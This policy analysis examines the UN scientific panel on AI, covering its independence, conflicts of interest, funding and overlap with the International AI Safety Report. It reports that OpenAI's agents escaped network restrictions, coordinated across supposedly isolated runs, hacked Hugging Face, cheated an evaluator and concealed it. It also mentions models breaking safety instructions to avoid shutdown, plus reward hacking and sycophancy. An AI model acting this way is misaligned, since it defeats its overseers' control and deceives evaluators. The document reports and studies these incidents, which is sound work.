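Several members have close links to governments, according to the UN's *Panel Members* page. Qinghua Lu is a research director at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Yutaka Matsuo, a professor in Tokyo, chairs an expert committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office. Andrei Neznamov, whose appointment Ukraine opposed, is a managing director at Russia's state-controlled bank Sberbank and chairs the country's national commission on AI ethics. The risk to members' independence varies, because scientists who disagree with ministers face far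 worse consequences in some countries than in others.

No single member can dictate a report that 40 people write. Keeping something out is probably easier, because authors who want broad agreement may drop a sentence that a few colleagues resist. Members who hope for a second term also have some reason not to annoy the governments that would reappoint them.

In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, published by the website Tech Policy Press, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) say it is unclear whether governments filter the text of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel has a stronger case on this point than they suggest. The General Assembly's resolution contains no approval step, the UN's *FAQ* rules out UN review or approval of the findings, and the panel states that its members had full discretion over the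 content.

Governments could have chosen a middle option. During the negotiations, the Oxford AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed that a separate advisory council review the annual report and add footnotes. Readers would then have seen the objections beside the scientists' words.

### Technology companies

According to the Council on Foreign Relations, four of the panel's 40 members have their main jobs at large US technology companies. Girmaw Abebe Tadesse leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya, Joëlle Barral leads research at Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel is a research director at Meta, and Silvio Savarese is Salesforce's chief scientist. None of the four is American, though two other members of the panel are. The UN General Assembly limits how many members can share a nationality or an employer, but not how many can come from one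 industry or from companies based in one country.

Other members have commercial interests too. Román Orús co-founded Multiverse Computing and is still an executive there, Tuka Alhanai is a founding partner of an AI services firm, and Vukosi Marivate co-founded the South African company Lelapa AI. The number of members with commercial interests depends on whether one counts founders of small companies as well as employees of large ones.

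The EU (2025) is stricter, since it wants the experts on its scientific panel to be independent of AI providers. That test would exclude the four employees and probably some of the founders. The UN panel would then lose people who know how companies build advanced systems. In countries with few AI researchers, the people who start companies may also be the people a global panel needs. Excluding employees and founders would not remove companies' influence either, because industry pays for much academic AI research.

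The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has been willing to criticise a leading company. Its September brief on the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents found failures of basic cybersecurity. This finding is a weak test of the independence of panel members who work for Google and Meta, because those companies compete with OpenAI. The panel also concluded that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and hide what they do. This conclusion is a better test because it raises doubts about methods used across the industry.

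The July report's accuracy figure for SberHealth's AI assistant looks more questionable, because SberHealth belongs to the same group as Neznamov's employer. The source is weak whoever chose it. There is no evidence that Neznamov suggested or wrote the passage, but readers cannot find out whether he stayed out of the decision to include it.

Companies can also influence an assessment by supplying its evidence. Tucker and colleagues object that the panel relies heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them, even though it warns about developers testing their own systems. One of their examples is an estimate of how quickly the length of tasks that AI agents can complete doubles. That example is weak because the estimate comes from METR, a non-profit.

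flyingpenguin's blog post *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI* says that the UN panel's account of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model rests on two Anthropic web pages and an article from Mozilla, a partner in Anthropic's project. Outsiders can check Mozilla's count of fixed bugs more easily than Anthropic's description of its own model, but both organisations had an interest in what they were reporting. The Safety Report marks sources from AI companies with an asterisk, and the UN panel could do the same with almost no extra work.

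### The Byline Times allegation

In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, published by the British news outlet Byline Times on 25 September 2026, Ahmed (2026) alleged that the panel has "close ties to donors who financed the AI giants they have assessed". The headline names the companies as OpenAI and Anthropic.

The headline quotes only one word of the UN's answer, "conflicts". That could mean that officials admitted a problem with the panel's work, or just that members had interests to declare. The General Assembly expected some members to have conflicts, since it required candidates to disclose "all conflicts of interest". The UN could therefore acknowledge that conflicts exist without admitting that they changed a finding.

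"Ties" can mean many things too. Suppose a foundation owns shares in an AI company and pays for a professor's research on child safety. The professor gains nothing when the shares rise, but may still hesitate to upset the foundation. To judge the risk, a reader would need to know how much the foundation paid, whether it was still paying, and which parts of the report the professor worked on. A job at Meta or Google is a much more direct tie, and the UN lists those jobs on its website.

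Ordinary connections can also look sinister when they are listed together. Common Dreams reported that Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, would co-chair the ITU's AI for Good Global Commission. Salesforce's chief scientist sits on the UN panel, and two ITU officials work in the panel's secretariat. These links are all public, but they don't show that Salesforce influenced anything the panel wrote.

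Published declarations would settle some of these doubts. The General Assembly requires members to disclose their interests but does not require anyone to publish the disclosures. Under the UN's 2002 regulations, experts file financial statements only if the Secretary-General asks for them, and the statements stay confidential. The UN's page about the members gives short biographies but no declarations.

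Tucker and colleagues point out that other scientific bodies do more. The European Medicines Agency has a searchable database of its experts' declarations of interests. The World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and reports. The UN's climate panel keeps its experts' declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them.

### The UN's own staff

Governments wanted staff from across the UN system, rather than the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, to run the panel's secretariat. But the head of that office, Amandeep Singh Gill, coordinates the secretariat.

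Governments got part of what they wanted. The panel's July report names 21 people in the secretariat. Nine, including Gill, are from his office and handle coordination, fundraising, logistics and communications. Another nine are rapporteurs from five other parts of the UN, including UNESCO and the human rights office. The other three are editors from the United Nations University. The resolution did not say who should coordinate the work, so putting Gill in charge did not break its terms.

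The editors' position matters most for independence because they help draft the text. They answer to the panel on content and to the university on administration. This arrangement is sensible, but they must also share their work within the secretariat, so Gill's office can presumably see drafts.

The UN's role has still grown beyond the administrative and logistical help that governments wanted. The UN now lists "other substantive support as requested by the Panel" among the secretariat's tasks. It also says that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work, but this statement appears on a website, not in the resolution.

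The experts' declaration forbids them from taking instructions from sources "external to the Organization" and calls for them to serve the UN's interests. These rules make sense for a human rights rapporteur who investigates on the UN's behalf, but they fit less well with a panel whose founders wanted it to be independent of the UN too.

Nobody has shown that UN staff changed any of the panel's findings. The clearest possible sign of UN influence is the panel's suggestion that a UN-based platform is a promising option for talks on AI. The members may have believed this themselves, as many people outside the UN do, but the overlap between the panel and the UN affects how outsiders see them. *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* (McNeil, 2026) describes the panel as the latest of several UN initiatives "aimed at shaping global AI governance", which is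 not how a purely scientific body would want to be seen.

### Who pays

The panel relies on voluntary contributions. Its secretariat thanks four donors and says the panel could not have carried out its responsibilities without them. They are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, part of a philanthropic group set up by eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife, Pam.

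All three countries have citizens on the panel, but so do 34 others. Spain also co-led the negotiations that created the panel and hosted the members' meeting in April. None of this shows that a donor asked for anything in return. A more practical worry is that the panel has so few donors that losing even one could disrupt its work.

The report does not disclose how much each donor gave, how much of it was in cash, or whether any conditions applied. In its resolution, the General Assembly called for contributions to be "made public in the interest of full transparency". Publishing the donors' names without the amounts arguably falls short of that.

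Tucker and colleagues find it awkward that a panel warning about concentrated power depends on money from three rich governments and a fund built on technology wealth. They want donors to pay into a common pool so that nobody can link a government's money to a particular report. A pool would help more if it had more than four contributors.

A Tech Policy Press article criticises an AI panel that a UN advisory body proposed. Notes below the article disclose that Virginia Dignum, one of its writers, served on that advisory body, and that Tech Policy Press has received grants from the Omidyar Network, which supports the panel. These disclosures let readers decide for themselves how much either connection matters.

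### The missing rules

In resolution 79/325, the General Assembly does not specify who checks a member's disclosures, when a member should step aside, how outside experts should review a draft, or how much agreement the panel needs before it publishes a finding. The Council on Foreign Relations reported in June 2026 that the co-chairs and vice-chairs would have to write and apply these rules. They may have agreed on some privately, but the panel does not appear to have published any rules of procedure by early December.

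The UN's general regulations fill part of the gap. Experts on mission may not help to manage a business, or hold a financial interest in one, if they or the business could benefit from their UN position. An expert with such an interest must sell it or formally withdraw from the matter concerned. Read strictly, this could affect a company scientist on the panel who owns shares in their employer, whenever the panel writes about the company's products. Tucker and colleagues call for rules on when members must withdraw, but don't mention that a general one already exists.

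But the conflict-of-interest procedure suits the UN panel badly. The Secretary-General decides whether a conflict exists, after consulting whoever appointed the expert. The General Assembly appointed the panel's members, and its 193 governments seem unlikely to discuss one scientist's shares. The Secretary-General also recommended the members, which gives him some reason to avoid finding fault with them.

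The EU's scientific panel has less freedom than the UN panel to decide how it works, because its experts need the secretariat's agreement to the rules they adopt. Under the EU's *Rules of procedure* (2025), the experts must adopt these rules, including rules on voting, by a simple majority and review them at least every two years.

Clear rules would matter most when there is no obvious answer. For example, Meta has released several open-weight models. If the UN panel assessed the risks of such models, a member employed by Meta might know the most about them and also have the most to gain from a favourable finding. Under one possible rule, that member would answer colleagues' questions but leave the drafting to others. Without a published rule, readers have to trust that the members handled the conflict of interest well.

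### Does the panel's text support the critics?

Tucker and colleagues say that their concerns are not evidence of capture. They want the panel to demonstrate its independence, not just assert it. They also complain that the panel's report presents a smooth consensus, although its mandate requires it to document scientific disagreement. The panel set itself that standard in the report's opening pages, and the General Assembly's resolution does not mention disagreement.

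The members described disputes between researchers, for instance over AI's effects on jobs and growth, but not disputes among themselves. Tucker and colleagues misquote the disclaimer as "no member endorses every point". The panel wrote that no member "is expected to endorse every single point", which leaves open whether some members did endorse them all. The disclaimer's next sentence does not clarify this, because it describes the members' agreement as "broad, but not unilateral", where the panel presumably meant "unanimous".

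Tucker and colleagues also argue that the report puts frontier AI and catastrophic risk first, much as some prominent members do in their own research. The eight headline findings on the contents page only partly support this. Those on the pace of progress and on AI agents deal mainly with advanced capabilities, while the rest cover subjects such as concentrated power, unequal access and human rights. But the critics are right about the method. The members wrote that they had focused on "some of the most pressing" opportunities and risks, but they did not explain how they chose them.

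The article ends with five proposals. The panel could adopt three of them itself: publish its method for weighing evidence and settling disagreements, publish records of its deliberations, and show competing views and members' confidence in each. Governments and UN officials would have to help with the other two. One is full declarations of interests and funding, with a standing committee to review conflicts. The other is pooled funding, with a firm separation between the scientists and Gill's office.

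Confidence ratings and public declarations would probably do the most good for the least money. Publishing the deliberations could make a scientist who depends on a government speak less freely, because that government could read the record. Tucker and colleagues do not discuss this risk. The panel could publish outside reviewers' comments and its replies, as the climate panel does, and keep its members' discussions private.

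### A definition without developers

Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, makes a different objection, that the panel's definition of AI hides the people who make it. In 2019, OECD governments described AI systems as working towards "human-defined objectives", but they dropped "human-defined" in 2023. EU lawmakers used similar wording in the AI Act but described a system as "designed to operate" with some autonomy, which at least implies a designer. The UN panel defines AI systems as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act", without mentioning objectives or designers.

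The passage supports Salvaggio on this point, since people appear in it only as the source of "human cultural traces", the writing, images and code that models learn from. But he goes too far in claiming that the people responsible for the harms are effectively absent from the whole report. The panel names companies in the United States and China as the developers of almost all leading general-purpose models, and Salvaggio himself quotes its finding that "design and deployment decisions" are the main drivers of harm.

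He is more persuasive about how the panel describes AI's behaviour. He cites its statement that chatbots "have developed sycophancy", the habit of telling users what they want to hear. This wording leaves out the developers, who strengthened the habit by the way they trained the models on people's feedback, and the executives, who chose to release the models. Similarly, the panel announced in September that "basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked" without saying in that sentence who had overlooked them.

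The definition may do less harm than Salvaggio fears. The EU's definition doesn't name developers either, but other parts of the AI Act impose duties on companies that provide AI systems. A government could copy the UN panel's definition and still hold companies responsible. The panel's wording is more likely to affect how officials think about a problem, especially if they read about what a chatbot did and never ask who decided to build it that way.

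Salvaggio also suggests that the definition reflects Bengio's concern with extreme risks, and that warnings about such risks serve as free advertising for the industry. He documents what the definition leaves out but infers the influence behind it. The OECD had removed "human-defined" more than two years before the UN panel first met. Warnings can also hurt sales, since a government that believed the panel's September brief would have good reason to restrict the AI agents that companies are trying to sell.

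### The Safety Report and the Network

The Safety Report depends more on one government, because Britain's AI Security Institute supplies most of its secretariat. The institute also tests AI models, so the report's writers may have to assess their host's research. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026) summarises a public discussion of the report in February 2026 with Bengio and the institute's director, Adam Beaumont.

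Bengio's leading role in both the Safety Report and the UN panel is a more unusual concern. His institute, Mila, helps staff the Safety Report's secretariat and says several people from its community also contributed to the UN panel's report. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) argued for keeping a broad UN assessment separate from a faster, narrower one on advanced AI. It warned that having one organisation lead both could compromise the narrower one's speed, focus and independence.

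Governments kept the two organisations separate but appointed the same leading scientist, Bengio, to both. He cannot dictate either text, since he works with 39 other members on one and more than 30 writers on the other. Still, if the same warning appears in both reports, ministers should not treat it as two entirely independent opinions.

The Network's members are government offices, so nobody expects them to be independent of governments. It matters more whether an institute can publish results that embarrass its own government or a company whose cooperation it needs. Joint testing offers some protection, because a government that wanted to suppress a result would also have to persuade the other institutes that saw it to stay quiet.

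## What does the UN panel add, and what does it duplicate?

The UN panel's July report and the 2026 Safety Report overlap most on advanced AI, including what it can do, how people might misuse it and whether they can keep control of it. The UN panel also covers subjects that the Safety Report leaves out, such as health care, farming and children's rights, and it presents its work to governments at the UN. Of the three main bodies still active, it appears to be the only one that has assessed the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. Its assessment relied mostly on facts that OpenAI and an outside evaluator had already made public.

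### What each report covers

| | Subjects |
|---|---|
| Both | Progress in capabilities, weaknesses in testing, cyberattacks, biological weapons, persuasion, loss of control, jobs, AI companions, open-weight models |
| Mainly the UN report | Uses in science, health, education and farming; economic growth; concentration of computing power; languages; privacy and discrimination; child safety; environmental damage |
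| Mainly the Safety Report | Trials of whether AI helps people make weapons; companies' safety frameworks; technical safeguards; how societies recover from harm; scenarios for 2030 |
| Neither in any depth | Military AI, copyright |

The division is partly deliberate, since Bengio and his colleagues narrowed the 2026 Safety Report to complement the UN panel's work. The UN panel's attention to benefits also addresses a complaint from 2024, when national advisers reviewed the interim Safety Report and Ireland's representative objected that its general tone was "excessively negative" (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024, *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks*).

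The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gave up depth to cover seven domains in fewer than 40 pages, and biological weapons get only a few sentences. An official who wants to know what the trials on weapons found, and how good those trials were, needs the Safety Report.

The UN panel's members also brought in evidence that a group of AI safety specialists might have missed. They cite an AI tool for community health workers in Rwanda that translates to and from Kinyarwanda, and research on clinical AI in Kenya that one member, Bilal Mateen, co-wrote. The reference list includes work by at least nine of the 40 members. This is hard to avoid when a panel appoints leading researchers, but it means members sometimes judged their own studies.

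UN officials have exaggerated how new the report is. In the UN announcement, Gill said it put the AI divide "into a shared scientific language for the first time", but the Safety Report's 2025 edition already had a section on the gap between countries that do AI research and those that don't.

### What the UN panel took from the Safety Report

The UN panel's report has 386 numbered references. Three are to the Safety Report series, and two of those are the same 2026 edition, which the panel lists twice. The panel cites the series in support of eight claims:

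- AI's capabilities are still improving, thanks to new training techniques and to more computing power when models answer.
- AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad sooner than many experts had predicted.
- Without independent testing, the public has to rely largely on developers' goodwill for assurance that AI is safe.
- AI may behave in ways that diverge from human goals and values.
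- Governments face an evidence dilemma.
- The instruments for governing AI are fragmented, concentrated within companies and insufficient.
- Developers cannot withdraw an open model after release, so attackers could go on using it, for example to write malware.
- Advanced models might help private actors obtain biological or other weapons.

Only eight of the UN report's several hundred citations are to the Safety Report, and the panel took most of its figures from original research or from groups such as Epoch AI. But it borrowed some of its most important ideas from the Safety Report, including the evidence dilemma, which frames the UN report's chapter on governance. On these points, the panel mostly added its endorsement rather than new evidence. If the next Safety Report cites the UN panel in return, readers might mistake two reports that rely on each other for independent confirmation.

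The two reports' measures of progress also look different but roughly agree. The Safety Report found that the length of programming tasks agents could reliably complete had risen from under ten minutes to half an hour in a year. The length therefore at least tripled, which implies a doubling time of about seven and a half months or less. The UN panel gives a doubling time of four to seven months, based on tasks that agents complete half the time.

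### Where their conclusions differ

The UN panel and the Safety Report differ most clearly on elections. The UN panel writes that AI-generated deepfakes have "heavily influenced" some elections, while the Safety Report found little sign of widespread AI manipulation outside the laboratory. A few serious cases would not contradict that finding. However, the UN panel's general statement is stronger than its case study, which says that experts disagree about AI's role in recent elections and that the annulment of Romania's 2024 presidential election is still in legal dispute.

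On biological weapons, the UN panel says studies show that AI is lowering the expertise an attacker needs, but it cites none of them at that point. The Safety Report is more guarded because the trials it reviewed gave mixed results. Both say the size of the risk is uncertain, but the UN panel is more confident that the risk is rising.

They also emphasize different things about loss of control. The Safety Report judged that AI systems were not yet capable of escaping human control, though they were improving. The UN panel did not repeat this judgment. It stressed that nobody has a reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems, and cited laboratory tests in which models broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Both can be right, since an agent may disobey and still be too limited to evade its developers for long.

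Some differences between the reports are due only to timing. The Safety Report covers evidence published before December 2025, so it could not include Anthropic's Mythos model, which found a 27-year-old flaw in an operating system known for its security. It also predates the latest results on CyberGym, a test in which agents try to reproduce known flaws in real software. The UN panel reported a top score of 83%, up from 23% a year earlier. On a subject that changes this fast, a second report five months later is useful even if it covers the same topics.

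### What happened at Hugging Face

Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations got around network restrictions, communicated across runs that were meant to be separate, and compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. They also cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. No human directed the individual steps, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*.

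Hugging Face reported the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI confirmed on 21 July that its agents were responsible. The dates come from *'Warning shots' for AI* by 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that considers losing control of AI the world's most pressing problem. The piece lists several early responses, including questions from the US Congress, an industry pledge and a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders to "ban superintelligence".

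The OECD's incident monitor reported the Hugging Face breach quickly but incompletely. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), an entry dated 25 July, describes one agent and an attack from 11 to 13 July. After OpenAI disclosed more, an entry dated 6 August, the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Autonomously Coordinate and Execute Cyberattacks on Hugging Face* (2026), described several agents that had coordinated for months. An official who read only the earlier entry would have badly underestimated the incident. AI wrote both summaries, and the OECD warns that they are not its official view.

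OpenAI also brought in two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how its models had behaved. METR said its review would be brief and would answer specific questions rather than look for every underlying cause, according to *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, by the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. Without waiting for the results, the institute compared the incident with its own list of warning signs for loss of control and found several, including an agent acquiring access it had no legitimate reason to have.

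METR's "Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration" (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. These findings mattered more than the early news reports because they showed the scale of the incident and a likely reason for it.

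By 1 September, Kahn's Fortune article *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face* (2026) had urged all companies to rethink how they secure AI agents. The UN panel released its brief later, on 21 September.

The Safety Report's team does not appear to have published anything on the incident by early December, and neither does the Network.

### The UN panel's brief

The brief mainly argues that three conditions together could lead to loss of control: an AI system has a goal that conflicts with what people want, it is capable of pursuing that goal, and its surroundings allow it to. In the press release for the brief, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), Bengio said that all three had occurred "in a real system, not a laboratory". That is only partly true, because although the agents damaged real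 systems, they started out in training and tests designed to bring out their hacking skills.

The panel defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. OpenAI eventually stopped its agents, so the incident was at most a partial or temporary example. The panel argues that this does not show that people could stop more capable agents, which may be better at finding loopholes and hiding what they do.

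The brief offers two explanations for what went wrong. The simpler one is that people neglected basic cybersecurity. The more worrying one is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal it. The panel discusses "reward hacking", in which a system scores well without doing the task as intended, and "reward tampering", in which it interferes with the scoring. METR's finding about the agents' motive fits the second explanation.

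The two explanations call for different remedies. If the problem was poor security, companies can isolate their tests better. If training produces agents that look for ways around the rules, better isolation may only delay further incidents. The incident is consistent with both explanations, and readers cannot tell from the brief how much each contributed.

The panel also argues that governments need to attend to agents as well as the models behind them, because an agent's failure can spread from one company or country to another. It suggests that AI safety may be becoming a matter of "collective security", a phrase diplomats usually apply to war and peace. It points out that no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern.

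The brief reviews how people manage risk in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and medicine, where they use incident reporting, independent scrutiny and several layers of safeguards. Panel member Qinghua Lu warned that these practices might not be enough as agents become harder to monitor. The brief makes no recommendations and does not estimate how likely severe loss of control is or when it might happen.

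Some of this caution is missing from the publicity. The press release states that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", a sweeping conclusion to draw largely from one company's failure. The headline of a UN News story reprinted by Global Issues, *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), turns the brief into a recommendation.

### How the responses compare

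| | OpenAI | OECD monitor | METR | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First publication | 21 July | 25 July | August | 21 September |
| Time after OpenAI's disclosure | – | Four days | Under six weeks | Two months |
| Non-public evidence | Its own records | None | Material from OpenAI, for a limited set of questions | None that it mentions |
| New findings or synthesis | New findings | Automated summary of news | New findings | Synthesis |
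| Review | Outside assessment after the first disclosure | Not an official OECD view | Scope set in advance; outside review unclear | Advance unedited version; outside review unclear |

Nobody was obliged to act on any of these publications. OpenAI had the strongest reason to respond to METR, because it had invited METR in, and the US Congress could question the company directly. The UN panel could only hope that ministers in New York that week would read its brief.

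The panel drew on the companies' disclosures, METR's investigation and wider research. Global Issues reports the brief's figures as around 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files that they exchanged. The number of agents matches METR's count. A reader who had followed the case closely would have known most of the facts before the brief came out.

The panel added an interpretation from an unusually broad group, which neither China nor the United States can easily dismiss as the other's propaganda. It also explained a complicated incident to diplomats who were unlikely to read METR's technical findings. This was useful, but it would have been more useful in August.

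### The case for a separate UN panel

The UN panel's clearest advantage is its membership. Experts from countries including Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde, and Saint Kitts and Nevis helped write its report, so they could influence which questions it addressed as well as how it answered them. The Safety Report's national advisers, by contrast, comment on a text that other people write.

Wide membership can make the science more acceptable to countries that felt left out of earlier talks. So far it has not gained the support of the United States, the government that matters most for frontier AI.

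The UN panel's wider scope is easier to defend, since the Safety Report does little to help a country find out whether a diagnostic tool works in its clinics or a chatbot understands its languages. No other international body regularly assesses AI's benefits and harms across all these fields.

The panel's supporters can also argue that it has a fixed audience of governments, at the Global Dialogue and at United Nations briefings like the one in June 2026. The Safety Report has no such guaranteed audience and relies heavily on whoever hosts the next AI summit.

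But fixed meeting dates are poorly suited to a subject that changes quickly. The brief came out more than seven months before the next Global Dialogue, which is in May 2027. At the faster rate given in the panel's July report, the length of software tasks that agents can complete would roughly triple in that time. Governments could discuss the brief sooner, but they are not required to.

### The case against

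Critics of a separate panel can argue that it asks the same experts to read the same papers. Bengio leads both reports, which cover the same problems in testing advanced AI. The UN also has a general Scientific Advisory Board, which published its own brief on AI deception in March 2026. The panel is therefore not the only UN body writing about the science of AI, though it may be, as it says, the only standing one that assesses it regularly.

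Other groups are working on similar topics. The Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), published in July, covers the control of highly capable systems, incident response and society's resilience. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents, including giving an agent only the access it needs, making sure people can interrupt it, and testing how groups of agents behave together. Companies may find these principles more useful than the UN panel's brief, since the panel avoids recommendations.

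There is less evidence that the two reports compete for money. Their known backers are different, and no donor appears to have switched from one to the other. Experts' time may be scarcer than money. The Safety Report's team published two updates in autumn 2025 but apparently none in autumn 2026, when the UN panel produced its brief. The two projects share a chair, which may explain the gap, but it could also be a coincidence.

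Conflicting messages have not been a serious problem so far. The reports agree on most of what they both cover, and their differences on elections and biology are mainly in the level of confidence they express. Still, a government that wanted to delay action could quote whichever report suited it, and nobody is responsible for explaining why the reports differ.

Lack of scrutiny is a stronger objection. The Safety Report goes through outside review, but the UN panel's July report apparently did not, and the panel released the September brief before editing was complete. The press release also repeats a sentence in a quotation from Lu, which is harmless, but a hurried mistake in the science might do harm. An open review process would also help the panel answer allegations about conflicts of interest, such as those Ahmed published four days later.

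The panel has promised to post updates to the brief and keep the earlier versions available. This is a sensible way to publish quickly, provided the members explain what they changed, though officials who download the first version may never see any corrections.

### The 2024 plan for two reports

Researchers expected overlap before the UN panel existed. In July 2024, the Oxford Martin School and the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, held a private workshop on how to assess AI's risks internationally. In the resulting paper, Pouget and colleagues argued that no single institution could do the whole job because the job's aims conflict. Including more governments slows a report, and covering more subjects makes it less coherent. Relying on peer-reviewed research makes it more rigorous but leaves out much of what AI companies know.

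The paper therefore recommended two reports. Governments and scientists would write a broad one together at the UN over several years, much as they do for the climate panel. Independent scientists would write a narrower one on advanced AI at least once a year. The UN report would earn political support, while the other would be faster and more technically detailed.

Pouget and colleagues warned that a purely scientist-led process at the UN might water down the content on AI risks and still fail to win governments' commitment, but governments created something close to such a process.

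The nearest precedent in the paper is the UN's committee on the effects of atomic radiation. The General Assembly appoints the committee, and governments supply data and review drafts but do not approve the reports. Pouget and colleagues expected this arrangement to work less well for AI, because radiation science is fairly stable and less tied to economic and security interests. The AI panel has even weaker ties to governments, which have no formal role in supplying its data or reviewing its drafts. The Assembly passes resolutions acknowledging the radiation committee's reports, and it could do the same for the AI panel's reports as an easy way to add legitimacy.

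Their prediction about dilution was only half right. The July report is thin on some advanced risks, but the September brief is almost entirely about them. They also expected a UN process to be slow, but the panel finished its first report in three months. It could work that quickly largely because governments did not have to agree on the text.

The warning about political commitment looks more accurate so far, because the first leaders to speak at the Global Dialogue engaged little with the panel's report. But it is early, and the climate panel also took years to gain influence.

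The UN report, like the Safety Report, is led by scientists and produced quickly, and most of the duplication follows from that choice. A slower UN report negotiated with governments would have overlapped less with the Safety Report, but it could not have responded to the Hugging Face incident within two months.

Pouget and colleagues also wanted a permanent host for the narrower report, and compared three candidates. They rated the network of AI institutes weak on global inclusion but strong on avoiding political disputes. The OECD had the best record of producing regular technical reports, but many countries see it as a club of rich nations. The International Science Council, which brings together scientific organisations, was more independent and inclusive but had less reliable funding.

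None of the three has taken over. Britain and Mila still run the secretariat, which the paper recommended only until something better was ready. The network's rating for avoiding political disputes has held up fairly well, since the United States has stayed in it while keeping its distance from the other two bodies. But its members have shifted their focus towards measurement methods, which makes it a less obvious host for a broad review of risks.

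The paper suggested coordinating through a formal agreement under which the UN would request the independent report as evidence, along with joint events and some shared experts. No such agreement appears to exist. The two projects rely on Bengio's role in both and on ordinary citation. Pouget and colleagues thought citation alone could work, and gave the example of the Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change that influenced UN work because people respected it. A shared chair is quicker than a formal agreement, but the link could disappear when Bengio leaves either post.

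Pouget and colleagues preferred two reports to one because they doubted that the UN could match the technical knowledge of Britain's AI institute. They thought a UN-led scientific report would probably be the most viable option if there could be only one.

### What no body covers

None of the three bodies assesses military AI, so a government that wants an international scientific review of, for example, how well AI chooses targets cannot get one from any of them.

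No international body can investigate a serious AI incident without the company's consent either. METR saw more than the UN panel because OpenAI gave it access, and METR's review covered only certain questions. Air accident investigators usually have a legal right to the wreckage and the flight recorders. If OpenAI had refused outside help, the UN panel would have had little to rely on except the two companies' own accounts.

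In 2024, Pouget and colleagues proposed a partial solution in which trusted intermediaries would collect test results and usage data from AI companies, remove sensitive details and pass the rest to scientists. One workshop participant reported real interest from industry. METR's work on the incident was close to this idea, but it was one arrangement with one company, and no permanent channel yet supplies such data to the UN panel or the Safety Report.

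Governments could also collect the evidence themselves. Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) describes a system in which countries gather data within a common framework, and the UN combines their reports and asks follow-up questions. The World Health Organization monitors epidemic risks this way. A similar system for AI incidents would give the UN panel evidence that the Safety Report does not have. But the General Assembly would probably have to expand the panel's mandate, and many countries would need help collecting the data.
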